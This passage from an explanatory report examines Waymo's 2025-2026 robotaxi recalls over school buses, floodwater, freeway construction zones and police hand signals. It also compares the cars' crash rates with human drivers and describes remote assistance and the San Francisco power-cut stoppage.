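or about one trip in 2,000. The check has only halved the risk, and improving it from 99 to 99.9 percent on the other mistakes would make almost no difference. Giving the check its own sensor would do far more. If a radar or lidar caught even 90 percent of the perception errors, the rate would fall to about one trip in 18,000.

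## What happened when Waymo changed its software after failures?

A rule that works in one release of a car's software can fail in the next because something around it has changed. Waymo's cars started driving past stopped school buses in September 2025 for this reason. Since then, the company has also had to deal with cars that drove into floodwater, entered closed freeway lanes and moved off when police wanted them to wait. Waymo reported each fault as a recall to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator.

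Waymo owns all of its cars and installs new software itself, so nobody takes them to a garage for a recall. The company stresses that a voluntary recall commits it to a fix without taking the fleet off the road (Quartz, 2026). Waymo also writes the recall reports, so the explanations of causes in them are its own. According to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*, the company had issued six recalls by June 2026. Two more followed in November.

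### School buses

American drivers have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. Waymo's cars stopped or began to stop, but some set off again too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software release dated August 20, 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September.

The software already had features to keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses, and these had not caused the problem before. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, it sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car then drove on to clear the path.

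Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software moves a car whenever it estimates a more than 50 percent chance that the car is blocking a bus. If the old prediction method gave 30 percent for a bus letting children off and the new one gives 60, cars will start passing school buses even though nobody changed the rule. This is a kind of distribution shift inside the software, in which one part starts sending another part inputs that the receiving part was never tuned to handle. Testing the new prediction method alone might not reveal the problem, since its predictions could well be better on average.

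In the first known case, on September 22, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then kept going while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo found the case through its own monitoring, without a police citation. Engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such passes, and on October 30 the company's Field Safety Committee decided to issue a fix before the next regular software release. Waymo updated all affected cars between November 5 and 17, finishing eight weeks after the first known case. The new software prioritizes staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of another vehicle's way.

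In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the software fix. Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). Waymo knows of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. The counts differ partly because Waymo counted only citations it linked to this fault.

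It is not clear whether illegal passes continued after the fix. Koopman writes in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that they did, but gives no dates. The last citation in the recall report is from November 14, when some cars were still waiting for the update, and the report doesn't state which software the cited car had.

Even a pass in December would not prove that this particular fix had failed, because there was probably more than one cause. Engineers had noticed a rise in passes, which suggests that some happened before the August release, and the November release included other improvements for school buses. The regulator, NHTSA, therefore asked about more than the fault Waymo described. Its questions cover any pass while the stop arm is out, and cars passing a bus that has only started to extend it. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal agency,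 has opened its own investigation.

Austin's school district asked for a simpler fix, which was for Waymo to stop running during the hours when school buses load and unload, according to The Robot Report. That would have addressed every cause at once, but Waymo would have lost a few hours of service on school days.

### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-per-hour speed limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles with the same fault.

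The car had detected the danger, so a rule could in principle have stopped it. But the right rule isn't obvious. Heavy rain leaves a lot of standing water, most of it shallow, and a car that stops for all of it on a fast road risks being hit from behind. To stop only for deep water, the car has to judge the depth from the surface.

On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted its cars' operating domain, using weather limits and map changes to exclude more of the times and places where fast roads were likely to flood. The recall report calls these restrictions "additional", so some were presumably already in force when the car entered the water. Waymo was still developing a final remedy in May, when NHTSA sent the company a letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), requiring an amended report that describes the remedy.

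The school bus recall covers software from an 11-week period, so the August 2025 release broke something that had worked better before. Engineers can repair a release like that by looking for what changed. The flood recall goes back to March 2022, so the software had apparently never handled deep water on fast roads properly. Until Waymo adds that ability, it can only keep its cars away from floods.

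### Construction zones on freeways

The recall for freeway construction zones also goes back to March 2022, and this fault has given Waymo the most trouble.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, six times in all | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved awareness of closures and the response to them |
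| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software from June 16 and resumed freeway service from June 25 |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight incidents in closed freeway lanes | Freeway service continued |
| November 9 | Three more incidents | California banned driverless freeway driving on November 11, and Waymo paused it in other states |

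After Phoenix, Waymo relied on what it calls operational mitigations. Koopman's example is not driving in construction zones already on the map. This suits closures that a road agency announces in advance, but the Bay Area cars made a different mistake a month later. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes that mistake to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone.

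That "and/or" covers two different faults. Changing a car's priorities can help if it recognises the cones but ranks them below another hazard, but if it doesn't recognise them at all, engineers have to improve its perception. The report doesn't identify the other hazards either. Koopman suggests that cars may have been getting around backed-up traffic.

Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles after 13 entries into freeway construction zones. None led to a collision or an injury, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*, but they were alarming for passengers. In a video with CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, a Bay Area couple describe their car speeding through a construction zone with police behind it.

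Waymo's first report to NHTSA, dated June 17, promised software to keep cars out of construction zones and to detect when they were in one, along with additional operational protocols. An amended version two weeks later lists what changed:

- The software recognises freeway construction zones better.
- It gives them a more suitable priority relative to other hazards.
- It slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one.
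- It responds better to emergency vehicles there.
- Waymo's staff track planned closures more closely and can give more remote assistance to a car that enters one.

This response was much more thorough than the one in April. Slowing down is especially useful because it helps regardless of why the car went wrong, though the car still has to detect that it may be among roadworks. Changing the priorities is harder to get right. If a lorry ahead stops suddenly and the only free space is behind the cones, entering the closed lane may be safest, provided nobody is working there, and a car that never crosses a line of cones would hit the lorry.

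### The autumn incidents

Cars entered closed lanes again in October. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 incidents, citing the new recall, number 26E086. In one of two episodes that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) described in more detail, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on November 5. These entries are presumably among the eight incidents up to November 6.

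The other episode, on November 6, involved a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, in which highway patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. A Waymo car tried to get past. Rivers reports that it briefly drove onto the shoulder and that an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Three more cars were involved in closed-lane incidents on November 9, which means Waymo had kept its freeway service running after both episodes.

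The DMV acted two days later, barring Waymo from running or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. Its spokesman called the operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" in a statement carried by the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The agency acted because incidents had recurred after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed May 18, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

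Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere it had offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Potter explains in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company still drives on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Its service on ordinary streets continues. The recall Waymo filed the following week covers 4,488 vehicles with the fifth and sixth generations of its driving system. At the end of November, the only remedy was to stay off freeways.

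The DMV plainly thought the June fix had failed, but the public record allows other explanations. The new recall lists no incidents between June 25, when freeway service resumed, and October 1. At the autumn's rate of 11 incidents in 40 days, there would have been about 27 in those 14 weeks. If the list is complete, something changed around the end of September. It could have been a new software release, as with the school buses, or more freeway driving, or a different kind of closure. Waymo has not publicly explained the change.

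Judging the fixes also depends on what counts as the same failure. Ramp signs in Phoenix, cones in the Bay Area and a rolling police roadblock could be one kind of situation ("the road ahead is closed") or three. If they are one kind, the fault came back after two rounds of fixes. If they are three, each fix may have worked on its intended situation while others remained, as in the fleet Koopman imagined with 100,000 kinds of surprise. The distinction makes no practical difference to a road worker. A human driver who understands that a road is closed can apply this to any mixture of signs, cones and police cars, and Waymo's software evidently could not do so reliably.

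Waymo's cars must also have passed many closures correctly, but the recall reports for the spring incidents don't give the number. Some cars still entered closed lanes with the June software, and without that number nobody outside the company can work out whether the software made this less likely.

### Many cars, one mistake

The 13 spring entries happened on three days, seven on May 18. Waymo's cars run the same software, so a closure that confuses one car is likely to confuse the next, whereas human drivers make this sort of mistake independently. The reports don't include the number of separate closures, but the evidence about how often the software fails is closer to three observations than to 13.

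Shared software also has an advantage, because one update can correct the whole fleet. A quick warning could help even sooner, since closing a stretch of freeway to the company's cars as soon as the first one fails there would keep the other six away. Koopman argues that a company with safety as its top priority would have begun investigating after the single event on April 11 instead of waiting for five more on April 19. Waymo's report mentions no committee meeting before April 20, though Koopman acknowledges that the company may have responded in ways it didn't report. The three incidents on November 9 support his criticism better, because by then the company had seen both the Route 101 closure and the traffic break.

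### Police officers directing traffic

Along with the recall for closed lanes, Waymo filed one for intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. Rivers reports that cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. This recall also covers 4,488 vehicles, but Waymo had developed the fix before filing. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a press report that the company had already deployed the update.

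The behaviour resembles the school bus fault, in which cars also stopped and then moved off too soon. Press accounts of the recall give no cause, so the two faults may have different causes. Hand signals are also hard to interpret, because an officer can overrule a green light, and someone waving on a pavement may only be greeting a friend.

### Narrow restrictions and broad ones

Waymo restricted or stopped freeway driving in April, May and November 2026, but by the end of November it had reported new freeway software only after the May incidents. Restrictions took effect faster than software changes. The flood limits were in place on the day of the incident. The school bus software took eight weeks from the first known case, and the freeway software took more than five weeks from May 18 to the return of service.

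A restriction works better when the company can easily tell where it applies. A ban on all freeways is simple because the map shows which roads are freeways, and that rarely changes. Avoiding only freeways with construction requires an up-to-date list of closures, and crews can start late, move their cones or close an extra lane. Flood restrictions depend on forecasts and on knowing which roads collect water. Koopman concludes that such narrow restrictions are hard to carry out because the company has to track hazards as they arise.

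Seven cars drove into closed lanes a month after Waymo introduced its narrower measures, which supports his view. But a broad ban sends passengers onto slower streets, takes away trips that nearly always went smoothly, and gives the company less experience with the situations it needs to master. Combining a narrow restriction with a car that slows down when it detects cones should be safer than using either alone, but the June plan did roughly that and evidently wasn't enough.

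### Which parts were learned?

The recall reports don't identify which faults lay in learned components. Neural networks usually predict what other road users will do, so the August 2025 change may well have involved one, but the report mentions only a "method". It also doesn't state whether engineers wrote the features about priority vehicles by hand. Koopman asks whether the repeated failures are a side effect of moving to end-to-end machine learning, but he offers no evidence for this, and the recall reports contain none.

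Whether engineers ranked construction zones against other hazards by hand or a network learned the ranking would affect how far to trust the repairs. Engineers can change a hand-written ranking and check it directly, but if a network learned it, they have to retrain the network and then test widely for side effects. The recalls are therefore good evidence that fixes to a large driving system can fall short, but weak evidence about whether learning is to blame.

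### Waymo's defence and California's conditions

Waymo describes the two November recalls as a standard part of its approach to safety. It has called the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents" and points out that they caused no injuries or collisions. It also cites crash rates well below those of human drivers. This defence has some merit, since the company caught the first school bus case itself and extended the freeway pause to states where California's order did not apply.

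The recalls list 24 entries or incidents in closed lanes and construction zones, none with a collision, but this is weak evidence that such events rarely lead to collisions. By the exact formula behind the rule of three, 24 events without a collision rule out only a collision risk above about 12 percent per event. The evidence is even weaker because several cars often went wrong on the same day. The DMV was concerned about the people and equipment inside these zones, and a one-in-ten chance of hitting someone or something would be far too high.

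Before California lifts its restriction, the DMV wants Waymo to prove that its corrected driverless system reliably detects and responds to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, according to Potter, who says the agency has set no timetable. The DMV has not published a pass mark either. If it wanted 95 percent confidence that a car mishandles fewer than one closure in 100, Waymo would need 299 independent encounters without a mistake, all on the same software. Waymo's specialists can collect some of these with their hands near the wheel, and simulators can add more. But the fleet apparently went 14 weeks without a listed incident after the June fix, so a clean record on closures this autumn would not guarantee one next spring.

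## Do driverless cars crash less than human drivers, and under what conditions?

On ordinary streets, Waymo's cars have crashed far less often than human drivers, but they repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes in 2026. By the end of June 2026, they had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they were in 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas. Insurance researchers using a different method found a similar reduction. Both results apply only to Waymo's cars on surface streets in a few cities with little snow.

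### Injuries, airbags and serious crashes

| Outcome, through June 2026 | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals treat the human rate as exact, so they account only for random variation in Waymo's crashes. Three serious crashes is a small number, but chance can't plausibly explain the difference between 3 and 58.

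*Do time of day and day of week matter*, Waymo's latest peer-reviewed study, covers 127 million miles through September 2025. In it, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues found that Waymo's cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers (95 percent confidence interval 77 to 88), 86 percent fewer crashes with an airbag deployment (80 to 93) and 90 percent fewer with a serious or fatal injury (78 to 100).

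The reduction depends heavily on the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. They had 2 single-vehicle injury crashes instead of 72, and 7 with pedestrians instead of 93. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes instead of 169, a much smaller percentage reduction. Front-to-rear crashes now make up nearly half of the fleet's injury crashes, and even careful driving has a limited effect on whether a car is hit from behind.

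### How Waymo calculates the human rate

To estimate how often human drivers crash, Waymo uses police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on surface streets. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashed after 100. A Waymo car's collision with another car is also measured against only the Waymo car's mileage, so counting vehicles makes the comparison fair. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

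The next step adjusts for where the cars drive. If *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of Waymo's miles in area *i* and *r*<sub>*i*</sub> is the human crash rate there, the benchmark is

Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub> × *r*<sub>*i*</sub>.

Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a tenth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.4. A driverless fleet that does half its driving downtown should be compared with 4, the rate human drivers would have if they did the same.

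A fair comparison also needs to define a crash the same way for driverless cars and human drivers. A federal standing order requires operators of driverless cars to report even very minor contacts. In 41 percent of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour. Human drivers rarely report such bumps, so Waymo focuses on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags. It also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data omit untouched vehicles too. That is consistent, but it means that if a Waymo car stops abruptly and two cars behind it hit each other, the crash doesn't count.

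About 32 percent of injury crashes involving human drivers are never reported to the police, according to a national estimate. Waymo corrects its injury benchmark for this, in effect dividing the police-reported rate by 0.68. The correction is uncertain and may vary between cities. Without it, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74 percent lower.

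Those figures don't account for the time of day. Scanlon and colleagues accounted for it with hourly traffic data and found that human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. were two to six times the average. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that its fleet does about four times as large a share of its driving overnight as the average person. People driving at the same places and times as Waymo's cars would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the general population.

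### A check by insurance researchers

Waymo staff produced these studies, and the company has an interest in the results. It publishes the studies' crash identifiers and mileage, so outsiders can repeat the calculations. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) went further in *Rise of the machines* by using a different method. They work with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group.

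Three researchers read the federal reports on driverless and supervised test cars from July 2021 to December 2024. For each crash, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company name on the side. At least two had to agree, or all three discussed the case. Of 736 crashes, 159 qualified as reportable or possibly reportable, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars without a driver. Waymo's rate over about 50 million miles was 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is 68 percent lower (60 to 75), and the rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower (68 to 89).

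The results varied between cities. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, based on only two crashes. Teoh and colleagues counted three crashes with cyclists, too few to judge. This was slightly more than expected, but the interval ran from 62 percent fewer to more than three times as many. Waymo's larger and more recent data show a clear reduction in crashes with cyclists, with 9 injury crashes compared with an expected 65.

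The two human benchmarks differ widely. For San Francisco, Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS put the rate at 1.27. Their benchmark covers the whole urban area and doesn't correct for unreported crashes, whereas Waymo's gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars operate. A percentage reduction is therefore hard to interpret unless the benchmark is given. But even in the comparison least favourable to Waymo, its own injury crash rate of 0.67 across all its cities is 55 percent lower than the human average of 1.49 from Teoh and colleagues.

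The study is not completely independent of Waymo, because the company supplied the mileage and wrote the crash descriptions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) shows that the wording of such descriptions can matter. Jang had a language model read descriptions from all operators. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model reached that conclusion from the text in only 7 of them.

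Teoh and colleagues may also have left out some crashes that belonged in the comparison. Police were involved in about 92, or 16 percent, of the crashes the researchers judged too minor to report. If all of these had counted, and Waymo's driverless crashes had risen in proportion, the driverless crash rate would have been about 2.0 per million miles, still half the human rate.

Jang's main comparison is of the share of each group's crashes that are of a given type. This requires no mileage data, so it can include every operator, but it can't show which group crashes more. In most versions of the analysis, the shares of single-vehicle crashes and of crashes in which one car turns across another's path were well under half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. In fairly serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car hit the other vehicle about 0.12 times for every time it was hit,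 while for human drivers the ratio is 1. These findings are consistent with the crash types in which Waymo reports its largest reductions. They provide little evidence about other companies, because Waymo's cars account for 79 percent of the driverless crashes that Jang compared.

### Empty cars and drunk drivers

A human-driven car always has at least one occupant who could be injured, but about half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS study's crashes were empty. Jang estimates that the empty cars account for about 42 percent of the apparent difference in how often a crash injures someone.

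Empty cars have a smaller effect on Waymo's overall record. In the IIHS study, 15 of the 33 crashes with occupied cars caused a known or possible injury, compared with 6 of the 31 with empty cars. If the empty cars had caused injuries as often as the occupied ones, there would have been about 29 such crashes instead of 21, and Waymo's injury rate would have been about 74 percent below the human rate instead of 81 percent. Waymo points out that its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and its rate of airbag crashes is as far below the human rate as its rate of injury crashes.

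Critics also object to comparing Waymo with all drivers, including drunk, tired and distracted ones. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that beating this average does not make a car "safe". Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. More than half of the injury crashes that Waymo says it avoided in the 127 million miles (189 of 359) would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m., when drunk and tired driving are most common. A comparison with sober drivers would therefore show a smaller benefit, though sober drivers would need an injury-crash rate less than a fifth of the average driver's to match Waymo.

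The right comparison depends on the decision. A city deciding whether to allow robotaxis would want to compare them with all its current drivers, including drunk ones, because those are the drivers they would replace. A sober passenger choosing between a robotaxi and driving home would want a comparison with sober drivers.

### What insurance claims add

Insurance claims include damage that is never reported to the police, and liability claims are better evidence of who was responsible. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two studies of liability claims. The first covered 3.8 million miles and found 76 percent fewer claims for property damage and none for bodily injury. The second, summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), covered 25.3 million miles and found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and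 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers overall.

The second study also compared Waymo with people driving recent cars with modern driver-assistance features. The reductions were 86 and 90 percent, so the age of other people's cars explains very little of Waymo's advantage. Waymo was involved in this research, as it was in the crash studies, and the study covered less than a tenth of the miles the fleet has now driven.

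### Too few deaths to compare

Waymo includes deaths in its "serious injury or worse" category but does not yet compare them separately, because it has driven too few miles. In the IIHS study, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 0.022 per million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 50 million miles would have included about 1.1 fatal crashes. There were none, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of the same result.

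At the human rate, 271 million miles of driving would produce about six fatal crashes. If Waymo's cars had been in two, a fleet no safer than human drivers would still have had about a 6 percent chance of doing as well. Comparing fatal crash rates is therefore becoming possible, but the results will be rough for some time. Waymo has probably now passed Kalra and Paddock's minimum of 275 million miles, but that minimum assumed no deaths at all.

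### Roads outside the comparison

All of these results come from surface streets, so they don't cover the freeway driving that California stopped in November. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also point to Waymo's use of pre-mapped urban roads. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. The benchmark accounts for location but not for every difference between streets.

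Results from one city may not apply to another. On surface streets, human drivers in Memphis are in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as those in Boston, according to Waymo's research. A driverless fleet with the same crash rate in both cities could therefore compare much better with human drivers in Memphis than in Boston. Waymo's comparison also lacks data on snow, for both its own cars and human drivers, because the five areas it covers get almost none.

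### Harms that cause no crash

A Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, The Verge Today reports. No vehicles collided, so the delay would not appear in crash statistics. Streetsblog USA (2026) objects that these statistics also miss driverless cars that stop in bike lanes or pass school buses. Delaying an ambulance can lead to a death, but no public data set counts such delays for both driverless cars and human drivers, so nobody can weigh them against any benefit from fewer crashes.

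Streetsblog USA also cites a finding that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15 percent more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars, which adds traffic. Waymo replies that total driving would have to increase by over 80 percent before injuries rose. The correct threshold depends on what the trips replace. With 82 percent fewer injury crashes per mile, a Waymo car could drive about 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile it replaced before injuries increased. But if the passenger would otherwise have taken a train or stayed at home, every mile adds some risk.

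### Tesla and Baidu

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car, an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. It began offering some rides without a monitor in January 2026. The crash record for monitored rides reflects both the software and the monitor, so it can't be compared with Waymo's driverless record unless Tesla also reports how often the monitor stepped in. Crash figures from customers' Teslas have a similar problem, because a driver is supervising the software.

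The IIHS study and Jang's comparison both end in December 2024, so neither includes Tesla's service. Extending them would not be simple. Teoh and colleagues could calculate rates only for Waymo, because other operators publish little or no mileage and no national rule requires them to. Companies can also black out the descriptions in their federal reports, sometimes entirely, which makes it impossible to judge from the text how serious a crash was or who hit whom. They also record driverless operation differently. Cruise listed its driverless cars as having a remote operator, so when Jang selected crashes from 2021 to 2024 whose reports gave "none" as the type of driver, 455 of the 456 were Waymo's.

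With proper data, a useful first answer about Tesla would not take long. If its human benchmark were 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, the same as the human benchmark for Waymo, about 800,000 driverless miles without an injury crash would show with 95 percent confidence that Tesla's rate was no higher than the benchmark.

Baidu's Apollo Go, one of the largest Chinese robotaxi services, reported 3.1 million fully driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025. That is strong evidence of regular use on public roads, but it doesn't show how often the cars crash. American reporting rules do not cover Baidu's cars in Wuhan, and a fair comparison with human drivers would need crash reports, mileage and a human benchmark from the same Chinese districts. Human drivers in China and the United States also crash at different rates and report crashes differently, so fewer crashes per mile in one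 country would not show that its robotaxis drive better.

### The people who help Waymo's cars

A Waymo car can send a question to a remote assistance centre when its software is uncertain. A human agent there answers or suggests what to do, while the software keeps control of the driving. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 of these agents on duty at any time. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that they covered some 3,000 cars, or about 43 per agent. Half of the agents were in Arizona and Michigan and half were in the Philippines. Waymo was the only one of seven companies in a Senate inquiry that used staff overseas.

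The typical one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds from the American centres and 250 from abroad. At 15 metres per second, a car would travel 7.5 metres while a signal went to the Philippines and back, not counting the time the agent takes to read the question. Agents therefore can't rescue a car from sudden danger. A separate response team in the United States deals with crashes and the emergency services. According to Particle News, it has a tool that can make a stopped car move forward at 2 miles per hour.

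Waymo told the Senate inquiry that its cars resolve most of their requests for help before a person responds. It has given the number of staff, but the number of requests per mile would better measure how much the cars depend on them. The staffing does roughly limit how much help the cars can get. If each answer took a minute, 70 agents working without a break could handle 4,200 requests an hour, or 1.4 for each of 3,000 cars. One person could not steer 43 cars at once, so this arrangement differs from the remotely operated robots in some demonstrations.

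Human help can also introduce mistakes if a remote agent's answer can override the car's correct reading of the scene. Every company in the inquiry claimed that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but Senator Markey's office notes that a federal investigation into a Waymo incident casts doubt on this. Techyes's list of incidents related to remote agents includes one in which a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Austin.

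### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars stopped at intersections around the city, some blocking traffic, and the company suspended its service.

The cars were programmed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo later said they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car would sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it was safe to proceed. So many cars did this at once that the requests formed a backlog, and the cars waited in the road for responses.

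A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how staffing that is generous on an average day can be far too small when every car meets the same problem. Suppose 700 cars each send one request that takes an agent 30 seconds to handle. Spread evenly over an hour, the requests would keep about six agents busy. If all 700 arrive together, 70 agents would have ten each, and the last cars would wait four and a half minutes for an agent to start on their requests.

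Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This removes some of the cars' requests to agents, which should help more than hiring a few extra agents. The same problem could still occur if another event confused cars across a city, such as an earthquake or a phone network failure, which would also cut the cars off from the agents.

### Fewer crashes, stranger failures

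When traffic lights lose power, hundreds of cars in a driverless fleet can stop and wait for permission to proceed. Human drivers may be careless at a dark light, but they won't stop in the hundreds to wait for permission. The fleet can still have a low crash rate because the average mostly reflects common situations. Suppose that in every million miles of driving, human drivers have 3.7 injury crashes in ordinary traffic and 0.1 in unusual situations, while a driverless fleet has 0.4 and 0.3. The fleet would have 82 percent fewer injury crashes overall but three times as many in unusual situations.

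The numbers are invented, but Waymo's record follows the same general pattern. Alcohol, fatigue and phones don't affect its software, and its sensors cover every direction at once. This prevents many of the crashes that human drivers have at intersections or when they run off the road. Those advantages help little when a car detects an officer's raised hand, floodwater or a line of cones but misjudges how to respond. People use general knowledge in such situations, and they don't all make the same mistake at once, as cars running the same software can.

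How driverless cars compare with human drivers can change as a fleet expands. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars in 15 American cities that keep meeting situations they have no prepared response for. Waymo's published crash comparison covers five areas, and the miles it has driven in Phoenix are weak evidence of how often a car in a new city will meet an unfamiliar situation.
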